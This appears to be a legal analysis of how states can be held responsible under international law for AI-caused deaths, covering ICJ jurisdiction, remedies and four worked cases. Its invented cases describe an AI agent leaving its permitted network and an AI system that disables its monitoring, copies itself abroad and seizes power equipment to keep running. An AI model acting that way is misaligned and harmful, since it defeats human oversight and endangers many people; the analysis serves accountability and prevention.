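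If Klein had relied on a targeting program instead of an informant, the prosecutors would have needed to know how often the program was wrong and what he had been told about its errors. An honest belief might still have cleared him of a war crime. But an inquiry that accepted the program's output as an explanation without examining the program would not be thorough. The same standard applies to the American inquiry into the Minab school strike.

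Sometimes officials have committed no crime only because their state's criminal law is too weak. After the methane explosion in *Öneryıldız*, a Turkish court convicted two mayors only of neglecting their duties, fined each the equivalent of about ten euros, and suspended the fines. The European Court held that this response was a second violation of the right to life. It said that states may have to bring criminal charges when officials fully realise the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and fail to take the necessary measures. In Europe, then, a government that runs a dangerous AI system probably needs a law under which it can prosecute officials for gross carelessness. It could not excuse a failure to charge anyone by saying that it had no such law.

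Carelessness that falls short of a crime may still require a response. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to suppress all violations, not only grave breaches, but let them choose the means. An army could discipline the officer who skipped a test, retrain its operators and withdraw the system until engineers found the fault. If it put the same version back into service and more civilians died, its officials could hardly claim they had not known of the risk, and an inquiry might well find a crime.

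## Which court can hear the claim and what it can order

When a state refuses to investigate or pay, the victims need a court with power over it, but often no court has power over the states with the most advanced AI. A claimant state must show that it has standing, meaning the right to bring the complaint, and that the court has jurisdiction over the accused state. The Gambia's case against Myanmar made standing much easier to establish, but jurisdiction remains as hard to establish as before.

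### How an uninjured state can sue

A state whose people die in another state's AI accident can complain as an injured state. But if a government uses AI to kill a minority at home, perhaps no other state is injured. The Genocide Convention addresses this by making its obligations owed to all parties (*erga omnes partes*), so any party may invoke them even if the breach did not injure it.

In 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected, by fifteen votes to one, Myanmar's argument that The Gambia could not sue it under the Genocide Convention. Myanmar accepted that The Gambia had an interest in the Convention, but said the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in the refugees but had opted out of the court's jurisdiction over genocide disputes. The court relied on its 1951 advisory opinion, which said that parties to the Convention have no separate interests in it, only a common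 one. Any party can therefore sue, whatever the victims' nationality and despite Bangladesh's opt-out. The Gambia had pointed out that genocide is often directed at a state's own nationals, or at people it has stripped of nationality, so a nationality rule would leave no other state able to sue in those cases.

A state that is not itself harmed could use the same reasoning against a government that uses AI to rank members of a minority for attack, or against an ally that fails to restrain that government. In 2012 the court had already let Belgium sue Senegal under the torture convention on this basis. The 2025 climate opinion describes duties to protect the climate system as owed to all states, and a claimant might extend that to an AI system that endangers everyone, though no one has tried this. If faulty dam-control software threatens only one neighbouring state, the claim belongs to that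 state.

The claimant also needs an existing dispute with the respondent. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. The court dismissed the case against the United Kingdom, by the president's casting vote, because the British government could not have known that the two countries disagreed. The Gambia first sent Myanmar a diplomatic note, on 11 October 2019, and sued a month later after receiving no answer. The court treated Myanmar's silence as a further sign of a dispute. A state worried about a foreign AI programme should send a specific legal complaint well before it files.

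### Consent and the reservations to Article IX

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent to a single case, accept jurisdiction in advance by a general declaration, or join a treaty that sends disputes to the court. More than 70 states have made declarations, but the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The United States withdrew its declaration after being sued over its support for the contras, and France withdrew its declaration after being sued over its nuclear tests. Some declarations also have exceptions that could exclude disputes over military AI. India's excludes disputes connected with armed conflict, and Germany's excludes disputes about deploying its forces abroad or using its territory for military purposes.

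Most treaties that a claimant might invoke over AI do not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I have no clause that does so, and complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention go to the Security Council. The no-harm rule is customary law, so it has no such clause either. If a virus escaped from a government laboratory run by AI and harmed a neighbouring state, that state could normally sue only if both states had made declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction over such disputes, or if the responsible state consented afterwards.

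The main exception is Article IX of the Genocide Convention. It lets any party to a dispute about the Convention's "interpretation, application or fulfilment" bring the dispute to the International Court of Justice, including a dispute over a state's responsibility for genocide. But more than a dozen states have excluded or limited this article by a reservation, which is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to avoid one of its provisions. China does not consider itself bound by Article IX, and the United States requires its own specific consent in each case, so neither of the two leading AI powers can be brought before the court under Article IX without its consent. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and Israel have no such reservation.

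A reservation to Article IX can prevent the court from hearing a case. In March 2025 Sudan brought a case accusing the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide against the Masalit people of West Darfur, by arming and funding the Rapid Support Forces, a militia at war with Sudan's army. The Emirates denied this and relied on their reservation. Two months later the court refused urgent measures by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven, without examining whether the Emirates had armed anyone. It had ruled in 2006, in a case against Rwanda, that such a reservation is valid because it excludes the court's jurisdiction without changing the state's duties. The Emirates are therefore still bound to prevent genocide, even though Sudan cannot sue them at the court for failing to do so.

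A state that supplied AI and had made the same reservation would be equally protected from suit at the ICJ, however strong the evidence from server logs. The planned treaty on crimes against humanity would probably not change this much, because its current draft sends disputes to the ICJ but lets each state opt out.

### Claims that turn on an absent state

Even if the respondent has consented, the ICJ may refuse to decide a case that depends on the conduct of a state that is not before it. This rule comes from *Monetary Gold* (1954), in which Italy claimed Albanian gold that German troops had taken from Rome in 1943. Italy based its claim on Albania's nationalisation of a bank with Italian shareholders. The court refused to decide the claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. In 1995 it likewise dismissed Portugal's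 complaint about Australia's seabed treaty with Indonesia, because any ruling would have depended on whether Indonesia had lawfully taken over East Timor.

The rule seriously threatens claims against AI suppliers, because aid or assistance and complicity in genocide both require proof that the recipient committed the wrong. If an army uses a foreign targeting model to massacre civilians and its state rejects the court's jurisdiction, the supplier can argue that the court would have to find that state responsible in its absence. Germany is making this argument against Nicaragua.

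A claimant's best answer is to rely on duties that arise from a risk. Since the Myanmar judgment, the court can find that a supplier ignored a serious risk of genocide without finding that the recipient committed it. A respondent would object that calling another state a serious risk already passes judgment on it. The objection has some weight, but finding that a state poses a risk is a much weaker conclusion than finding that it broke the law.

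Another way round the rule is to sue the recipient as well, if it has consented, or to wait for a judgment against it. A state that had supplied Myanmar's army in 2017 could no longer object that the court would be judging Myanmar for the first time. The rule also protects only absent states, so the Emirates could not have relied on it if the case had depended on the militia's conduct alone. In 1992 the court let Nauru sue Australia over the mining of its phosphate, although Britain and New Zealand had shared in governing the island. If several governments' AI systems interacted and caused a disaster, a victim could probably sue any of those governments that had accepted jurisdiction.

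### Urgent orders

The court can issue a binding order, known as provisional measures, long before it decides a case. The claimant has to show four things:

- a treaty clause or declaration that appears, at first sight, to give the court jurisdiction
- rights that are at least plausible
- a link between those rights and the measures it wants
- a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

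The Gambia filed its case on 11 November 2019 and obtained an order ten weeks later, on 23 January 2020. Myanmar had argued that the claim was plausible only if genocidal intent was the sole explanation of the evidence. The judges said they would decide on intent at the end of the case. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* reported that they unanimously found the Rohingya faced an ongoing threat. The court ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, ensure that its forces and any irregular units it supported committed none, preserve evidence, and report after four months and then every six months.

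A claimant trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would easily show that mass death is irreparable, but would find it harder to show that the harm is imminent. In 2006 the International Court of Justice refused to halt the building of Uruguay's pulp mills because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat to the river. In 1973, however, it told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia, even though France maintained that the fallout was harmless and the court had not settled the science. The French tests were a known activity that took place in a known season, and Australia could measure the fallout.

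Suppose a government that has accepted the court's jurisdiction plans to put an AI agent in charge of its virus laboratory on 1 March. In January, engineers leak a test in which the agent bypassed its ordering limits in 3 of 20 trials. A neighbouring state that filed at once would have a fair chance of winning a court order. The judges might require the government to share its risk assessment and postpone the start until it had fixed the fault, and would very likely tell it to preserve the model and the test records. A claim that some company's next model could kill everyone would probably fail, because the claimant could not name a date or a mechanism and in most cases would also have no basis for jurisdiction.

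The International Court of Justice can issue an urgent order within about a day. It did so without a hearing in March 1999, when Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him anyway. France also continued its nuclear tests in 1973 despite an order from the court, and Russia ignored a March 2022 order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Urgent orders are most useful against a government that cares about its legal reputation or has officials looking for a reason to delay.

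### Routes outside a case between states

Where no state can bring a case at the ICJ, the main alternatives compare as follows.

| Route | Who can start it | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | The UN General Assembly, by vote | A statement of the law that binds nobody | No finding or order against a particular state |
| Human rights court | Victims or other member states | A binding judgment, often with compensation | Only member states, and mostly people on their territory |
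| Security Council | Any of its members can propose a decision | Measures that can bind every UN member | The veto |
| Countermeasures | The injured state, by itself | Pressure on the responsible state | The injured state pays if it has misjudged the law or facts |

No leading AI state could block a request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice by withholding consent. The 163 states that supported negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026 would be more than enough to ask the court what states must do to prevent mass death from AI. The court took about 28 months to answer the climate request, from March 2023 to July 2025. Its opinion confirmed that a state can be responsible for failing to cut emissions. It also dealt with remedies, which Verfassungsblog's *A Panoply of Consequences?* (2025) counts among the opinion's most significant but underexplored aspects.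 An opinion on AI could settle whether the no-harm rule covers software, but an answer as inconclusive as the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons would help the governments that want no new limits.

The great advantage of human rights courts is that victims can sue themselves. The European Court of Human Rights can also tell a government to hold off while the court considers a complaint, if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. Residents near a dangerous AI-run plant in Europe would therefore do better to apply to that court than to wait for another state to take up their case, though they must normally try their own courts first. People harmed by American or Chinese AI have no equivalent option. Neither country has accepted individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose views are not binding in any case.

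The Security Council could order every state to disconnect a runaway agent, within hours if its members agreed. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such an order. The Council is therefore almost useless against the AI of a permanent member or its close ally, but it may be the best body to act when an AI system threatens all five.

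Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a trade agreement, that an injured state may take to make another state stop its breach and repair the harm. The Articles on State Responsibility normally require the injured state to first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must not involve armed force or violate basic human rights. Disabling a foreign server from which an AI agent keeps attacking hospitals might qualify. A ban on selling chips to the responsible state would usually need no such justification, since states may stop selling them unless a treaty says otherwise.

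Countermeasures require a breach that has already happened, so before a disaster a threatened state would again have to rely on the due diligence duties. They also favour powerful states, because a small country has few obligations it can suspend that would put pressure on a stronger one. A government that wrongly attributes a breach and takes countermeasures commits a wrongful act itself. The Articles also leave open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, so suing Myanmar was legally safer for The Gambia than taking countermeasures would have been.

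### What the court ordered for the Rohingya

A state responsible for a breach must end it if it is continuing, give guarantees against repetition where the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Before the Myanmar judgment, Verfassungsblog (2026) noted the ICJ's long record of caution about remedies, but the judgment went further than that record suggested.

Cessation requires Myanmar to finally legislate, investigate and prosecute. A state that uses AI to select victims would have to take the program out of use and cut off anyone else who has access to it.

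*Guarantees of non-repetition.* The judges considered the nature of the duty, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition. *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that in earlier cases they had usually presumed that a state would not repeat conduct they had declared wrongful. They did not presume this of Myanmar, which still excluded the Rohingya and denied that they had suffered any harm. But the judges refused to order citizenship for all Rohingya because they found that this went beyond what was appropriate. A claimant in an AI case might therefore obtain a general guarantee, and perhaps a duty to test a system before using it again, but should not count on an order that prescribes the system's design or requires the state to admit foreign inspectors.

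*Restitution* means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. According to Libnanews' *Rohingyas*, Myanmar must allow and facilitate a safe, voluntary and dignified return, reunite families, give back or replace lost property, help trace the missing and identify the dead, and provide rehabilitation for the injured.

*Compensation* covers any loss that restitution cannot repair, provided the breach is proven to have caused it. It will go to the Rohingya as a group and to its members, not to The Gambia. The court did not set an amount. Myanmar has two years, until November 2028, to report on restitution and propose how much compensation it will pay and how. That deadline does not apply to the payments themselves. After Myanmar reports, the judges will hear both sides.

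The court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission had included this possibility in its 2001 Articles but admitted that it went somewhat beyond existing law, as Myanmar argued. Moffett (2026) adds in *Repairing a Genocide* that no earlier reparation scheme had explicitly based eligibility on a state's commission of genocide. The reparation order may be the most useful part of the judgment for victims of a government that uses AI against its own people, because a foreign state can now claim money for them as well as a declaration that they were wronged.

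### Delay and defiance

The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, and the argument over compensation has not begun. That phase can take even longer. The court ruled against Uganda in 2005 but did not decide how much Uganda owed the Congo until 2022.

South Africa sued Israel over Gaza in December 2023. According to the Mail & Guardian, South Africa's written reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's response on 22 May 2029. In the Myanmar case, judgment came about 23 months after the last written submission. At the same pace, South Africa would have its judgment in the spring of 2031. An AI system in service when such a case began would be long obsolete by the time of judgment, and its engineers would have moved to other jobs.

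Myanmar first disputed the vote. Its government spokeswoman, Khine Khine Soe, said on 20 November that a nine-to-six decision was unfair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court’s ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). Five days later, President Min Aung Hlaing announced that Myanmar would not comply in full and called the case a "one-sided accusation", according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar will not comply with ‘inappropriate’ parts of genocide ruling* (2026). The judgment is final and binds Myanmar whatever the margin, but the court cannot enforce it.

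The Gambia can take non-compliance to the Security Council, which can enforce ICJ judgments but has never done so, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). China could veto any attempt at enforcement. Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling ‘Unfair’* notes that China has raised concerns about judicial overreach and that the Chinese judge sided with Myanmar on all but one count. A veto would leave General Assembly resolutions and pressure from individual governments.

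Even a willing government would struggle to carry out the order on the return of the Rohingya, about 1.2 million of whom live in Bangladesh. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group that has also abused the Rohingya, now controls most of Rakhine State. A state that has lost control of an AI agent would be in a similar position if a court ordered it to stop the agent. The order would still oblige the state to do what it could, such as handing over access codes and warning the countries at risk.

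### When the harm cannot be undone

Restitution can return property or territory, but it cannot bring back the dead, and the compensation paid in its place has been modest. Uganda owed 225 million dollars for harm to people in the Congo, which comes to at most 22,500 dollars per death on the court's estimate of the toll. The true figure is lower because the sum also covered rape, injuries, the use of child soldiers and displacement. At 22,500 dollars per death, an AI disaster that killed a million people would cost the responsible state about 22.5 billion dollars. By comparison, Microsoft alone planned to spend 80 billion dollars on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. A government that weighed such a payment, years away and hard to enforce, against the advantage of deploying first would probably not be deterred.

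A late judgment is still useful after a disaster that most people survive. It can require compensation for medical care and rebuilding and bar the responsible government from using the same system again. It also establishes what happened, which matters when that government denies it. Other governments considering a similar system would then know that courts treat the failure as a breach, and their lawyers could cite the judgment.

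None of this applies to extinction, which would leave no claimant, no court and nobody to compensate. The law is useful against harm on that scale only before it happens, so a state that fears such harm should complain about a missing weapons review, a skipped risk assessment or a licence granted despite a failed test. If the responsible state has accepted a court's jurisdiction, the claimant should ask for an urgent order as soon as it has evidence about a particular system. If not, the claimant would do better to gather votes for an advisory opinion and find allies who will restrict access to chips and computing power.

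## Four cases worked from start to finish

Two of the four cases below are real attacks in which armed forces used AI, and two are invented. The real attacks together killed fewer than 200 people, far short of a catastrophe, but a court would have evidence from them to weigh.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while school was in session. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the building, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The second missile struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

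The exact toll is uncertain. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Earlier figures were higher. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch.

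Other facts are better established. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and Shalev notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility. In March President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

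What is publicly known about the causes comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They gave Bloomberg the following account, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026):

- The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noted changes there as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.
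- The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left little time to finalise more than 1,000 targets.
- Maven, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data, cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it is unclear why.
- The Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which ran the attack, from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site.

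AI's contribution is less clear. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played but thought a human had made the final decision. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

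Iran would not have to settle that point to have a good claim. Its best argument is the customary duty to verify targets, which binds the United States. The UN mission found in September that the United States had failed in this duty. Even if the law excuses reasonable mistakes, this one was hardly reasonable. A 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings, and the school was a fixed site that planners could have examined before the war began.

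The strike clearly counts as American conduct, because Central Command is a state organ. Some Palantir employees work at its headquarters to keep the software running, but nobody suggests that they ordered the strike. Iran's representative was right when he told the Security Council on 24 November, as Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reports, that the involvement of private companies could not shield a state from accountability.

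The analyst's note is the best evidence of what the United States knew. The analyst worked for the state, so officials could hardly plead ignorance by saying the note was in the wrong system. Even without the note, they should have known from the images and from the school's own website.

Causation is simpler than in most AI cases. The officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. Similar doubt defeated Bosnia's claim for compensation, but Serbia had only failed to stop other people from committing genocide. The United States fired the missiles itself, so Iran would only have to show that an unlawful attack caused the deaths.

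The duty to punish is more doubtful. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. But the mission is not a court, and recklessness is not enough for most crimes at the ICC. The ICC would probably have no jurisdiction anyway, since neither Iran nor the United States is a member. The United States must still investigate possible war crimes by its own forces.

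Its inquiry began in March. By July the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). Pentagon officials then planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, sources told Bloomberg (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). An election does not justify delay, although a thorough inquiry can take a long time. The head of Central Command also ordered this inquiry into his own command, which raises doubts about its independence.

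Iran has no court in which to bring its claim. The United States has no general declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, and the 1955 treaty that let Iran bring the *Oil Platforms* case ended in 2019. The United States could also veto any measure in the Security Council. Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране* reports that Iran has demanded full compensation, but its most realistic hope is a negotiated payment. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran sued at the ICJ. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability. Iran reached that settlement while its case was pending, and it could not bring such a case now.

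The United States would probably have met its duty by looking at a current image of each target before approving it. If that took ten minutes per site, 20 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in just over eight hours. The Pentagon should also have linked analysts' notes to the targeting database and told staff plainly what Maven did not check. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies, so the Pentagon could presumably have asked for one earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces do not get such features because they rarely ask for them.

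### Targets chosen by software in Ukraine

In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by onboard AI struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. According to *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, a Help Net Security opinion piece that relies on New York Times reporting, operators sent the drone towards the area and the AI reportedly selected the object to attack. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, the operators had programmed the drone to hit propane tanks. The two accounts are compatible if people chose the type of target and the software chose the particular one. The technical evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage, so a court would also want Russia's mission file.

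Two years earlier, a swarm of ten drones had hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that after a launch "everything will be dead" in the selected area.

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so the Bakhmut deaths alone do not show that Ukraine broke the law. Russia would also have to prove, for example, that Ukraine had not reviewed the weapon or that civilians were in the field. Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests that the swarm could not spare a soldier who surrendered or lay wounded. But a claim about this attack would probably fail without evidence that the swarm killed such a soldier.

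Ukraine has a much better claim over the Zaporizhzhia attack. Both states have joined Additional Protocol I, and the fuel station was a military objective only if it served the army, for example by fuelling its vehicles. If it served only civilian motorists, the attack was unlawful regardless of what the software did. If it supplied the army, the claim would depend on what Russia had done to verify the target and protect people nearby.

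Attribution is straightforward if Russian troops launched the drone, even though it had no link to a pilot. If a developer's staff launched it to test it, Ukraine would have to show that the army had instructed or directed them.

Proving what the operators knew would be harder. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the AI experimental, and the drone had failed to clear a building. Test records might show how often it hit obstacles in towns and whether it could recognise people, but Russia would hold those records. Ukraine could use the station's location to show that civilians were likely to be there. Causation should be easy to prove, because the explosion killed people on the spot.

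Russia has a duty to investigate, but Ukraine and the ICC are more likely to do so. Ukraine joined the ICC in 2025, so the court can try Russians for war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory. A prosecutor could more easily prove that the operators knowingly chose a civilian petrol station than that they foresaw the particular deaths.

No court is likely to hear Ukraine's claim against Russia itself. Russia has made no general declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, and it stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The victims' families can file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 to record losses from the invasion, but the register does not pay compensation.

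To meet its duties at Zaporizhzhia, Russia would have had to confirm that the station served its opponent's army, test the drone among buildings, and program it to abort in a safe place if it lost its path. If Russia could not tell who was near the tanks, it should have used a weapon with a live camera link or chosen another target. Ukraine could meet its duties near Bakhmut by limiting the swarm to a small area it had just checked for civilians and keeping a way to stop the attack if soldiers surrendered.

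### At a thousand times the scale

A thousand strikes like the one on Minab would kill about 156,000 people, and a thousand attacks like the one in Zaporizhzhia would kill 3,000. Manson and Chang report that the United States had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by early April, so a thousand fatal errors would involve fewer than 8 per cent of those targets.

The duty to verify would be the same for each attack, but the state's knowledge would be easier to prove after repeated attacks. A government that has destroyed one school may say it made a mistake, but after the tenth it can hardly say it did not know its data was bad. If all the strikes took place on one night, the state would have had no earlier errors to learn from, and the claimant would have to rely on evidence of how the state had tested its database and software.

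Continuing after many such strikes could also be evidence of a policy of attacking civilians, which could make the strikes crimes against humanity. It would not prove genocide without an intent to destroy a protected group. Suppliers would also come under more pressure, because they could no longer claim not to know how the army used their software. The number of schools hit would not affect jurisdiction, so Iran still could not sue the United States at the ICJ.

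### A cyber agent that reaches hospitals

Suppose in peacetime a state's intelligence service sends an AI agent to wreck a criminal gang's servers abroad. The service had tested the agent 50 times on a copy of the gang's network, and in two runs the agent left the part of the network it was permitted to enter. Engineers reported both runs, but the deputy director approved the launch because the other 48 had gone well. The agent spreads through a program that many hospitals use and disables hospitals in 12 countries, and 4,000 patients die as a result.

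The 12 countries would rely mainly on the no-harm rule. The state would answer that the rule covers physical dangers and not software, but this argument is weak when thousands of people have died. Breaking into the gang's servers may also have violated the sovereignty of the country that hosted them. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty, but the hospital claims do not depend on that question.

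The agent's conduct clearly counts in law as the state's own, even though the agent disobeyed its instructions, because an intelligence service is a state organ and the agent was its tool. The practical difficulty is proving which state launched it. Investigators would compare the copies found in the hospitals, trace the servers that controlled them and look for matches with the service's earlier tools. Judges may draw inferences from a state's silence, but they would first need evidence that points to that state.

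If the test report leaks, knowledge is easy to prove. Two escapes in 50 runs is a rate of 4 per cent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Even at 0.5 per cent, a launch that could kill 4,000 people would have an expected toll of 20 deaths. The service may also have intended to use the agent more than once. At 4 per cent per launch, 20 launches would carry a 56 per cent chance of at least one escape. The deputy director did not need to foresee which hospitals the agent would reach.

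The claimants' description of the breach affects how easily they can prove causation. If they complain that the service tested too little, the state can argue that further tests might have missed the fault. They should complain instead that the service launched the agent despite two known escapes, since nobody would have died if the service had waited. The state might add that some hospitals had neglected their security updates. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state's own negligence can reduce the compensation it receives, which may matter where a government ran the hospital. This is a poor argument against compensation for patients, who had no control over the updates.

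A plea of force majeure would fail, because the launch was the state's own decision. The state would then have to consider who should be punished. There was no armed conflict and no policy of attacking civilians, so nobody committed a war crime or a crime against humanity. The deputy director might be guilty of manslaughter under national law.

The ICJ could hear the case only if the responsible state had accepted its jurisdiction, and having 12 claimants instead of one would not change that. If the state had accepted it, at least one of the 12 countries would very probably have done so too. Even without a court case, the 12 could take countermeasures together, and their combined trade would give them more influence than most injured states have.

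After the two escapes, due diligence would have required the service to take roughly these steps:

1. *Stop and find the fault.* The engineers should have established how the agent got out and repaired the cause.
2. *Test the new version far more.* If the runs are independent and realistic, 50 clean runs still leave an escape rate of nearly 6 per cent possible. It takes about 300 clean runs in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.
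3. *Contain it from outside.* A 1 per cent chance of 4,000 deaths is still an expected toll of 40, so testing alone would not be enough. The service needed barriers that the agent could not alter, an expiry date and a working shutdown command.
4. *Prepare to warn and repair.* It should have had a removal tool ready and told foreign hospitals how to use it as soon as the agent escaped, even at the cost of exposing the operation.

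If the service could not do all this, it should have arrested the gang's members or asked the host country to disconnect the servers.

### A state-funded project that loses control

Suppose a government pays four-fifths of the cost of a private laboratory on its territory. The laboratory is building a general AI system to do scientific research. The system disables its monitoring, copies itself onto servers in 40 countries and takes over electrical equipment to keep itself running. Power and water supplies fail, and three million people die on every inhabited continent. Nobody selected the victims by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion.

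The Genocide Convention does not apply to these deaths, and without an armed conflict neither do the rules on attacks. Other states would rely on the no-harm rule, and people in the funding state would rely on the right to life. Both duties fit deaths caused by power and water failures reasonably well, but no court has applied either one to a runaway AI system.

As in the contras case, funding the laboratory does not make its conduct the government's own. The answer might be different if ministry officials had directed the experiment or approved giving the system internet access. A claimant would be safer relying on the government's own conduct in funding the project, letting it operate on its territory and failing to supervise it. If the laboratory had been abroad, the funding state would have had less power over it, and a claim against the host state would be stronger.

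The strength of the claim then depends on what the government had heard. If it had only general warnings about loss of control, it had to investigate, and a ministry that funded the project without asking for a risk assessment would probably be in breach. If it asked and careful tests found nothing, it would have a good defence. Suppose instead that the laboratory had reported in January that the system switched off a monitor during a trial, and the ministry renewed the grant in February without conditions. The government would then have known of the specific danger that later killed people, and could hardly call the disaster unforeseeable.

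Causation is doubtful because nobody may know whether better supervision would have kept the system under control. If known safeguards would have worked, the claimant has a good case for compensation. If none would have, more inspections might have changed nothing, and the claimant should instead argue that due diligence required the government to refuse the grant and forbid the experiment. That argument fits the evidence better, but a court would have to go further than any has gone to accept it.

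The 40 countries where the copies ran might share responsibility if they knew about the copies and could have disconnected the servers but did not. But they could argue that they had only days to act, while the funding state had months.

Probably nobody committed an international crime, since nobody intended the deaths or was virtually certain they would happen. The funding state would still have to investigate if it had a working government, and it could prosecute officials for gross negligence if its law allowed. Engineers who had warned the ministry would be the most useful witnesses.

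A state that survived could sue at the ICJ only with the funding state's consent, and claims for three million deaths could exceed what that state could pay. Before the disaster, a resident might go to a national or human rights court, and a neighbouring state might seek an urgent order from the ICJ if the ICJ had jurisdiction. Either would need something like the January report and a date for the next experiment.

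The government could have met its duty by paying the grant in stages, each only after outside experts had tested the system. It should have kept the system off the internet, required the laboratory to report any attempt to evade monitoring, and given a named official the power to cut the electricity. It should also have told other states about the danger and agreed with them how to disconnect servers in an emergency. When the monitor went off in January, it should have suspended the project until the laboratory could explain why and show that the fault was gone, and ended the project if the laboratory could not do so.

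### The four claims compared

The second column of results covers Zaporizhzhia. A claim over Bakhmut would probably fail at the first question because the known facts do not show a breach.

| Question | Minab | Zaporizhzhia | Cyber agent | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Succeeds: duty to verify targets | Succeeds: same duty, and a possible attack on a civilian object | Probably succeeds: no-harm rule, though untested for software | Doubtful: good arguments, but no precedent |
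| Attribution | Succeeds | Succeeds if Russian forces launched the drone | Succeeds in law, but proof of origin may be difficult | Doubtful for the laboratory's acts; succeeds for the government's own failures |
| Knowledge | Succeeds: analyst's note and satellite images | Doubtful: Russia holds the test records | Succeeds if the test report is available | Succeeds with the January report; doubtful without it |
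| Causation | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if the breach is the launch | Doubtful: better supervision might not have helped |
| Punishment | Doubtful: inquiry still secret | Doubtful: intent is hard to prove | Fails for international crimes; depends on national law | Fails for international crimes; depends on national law |
| Court | Fails | Fails against Russia; the ICC can try individuals | Doubtful: needs the responsible state's consent | Doubtful before the disaster; probably fails after it |
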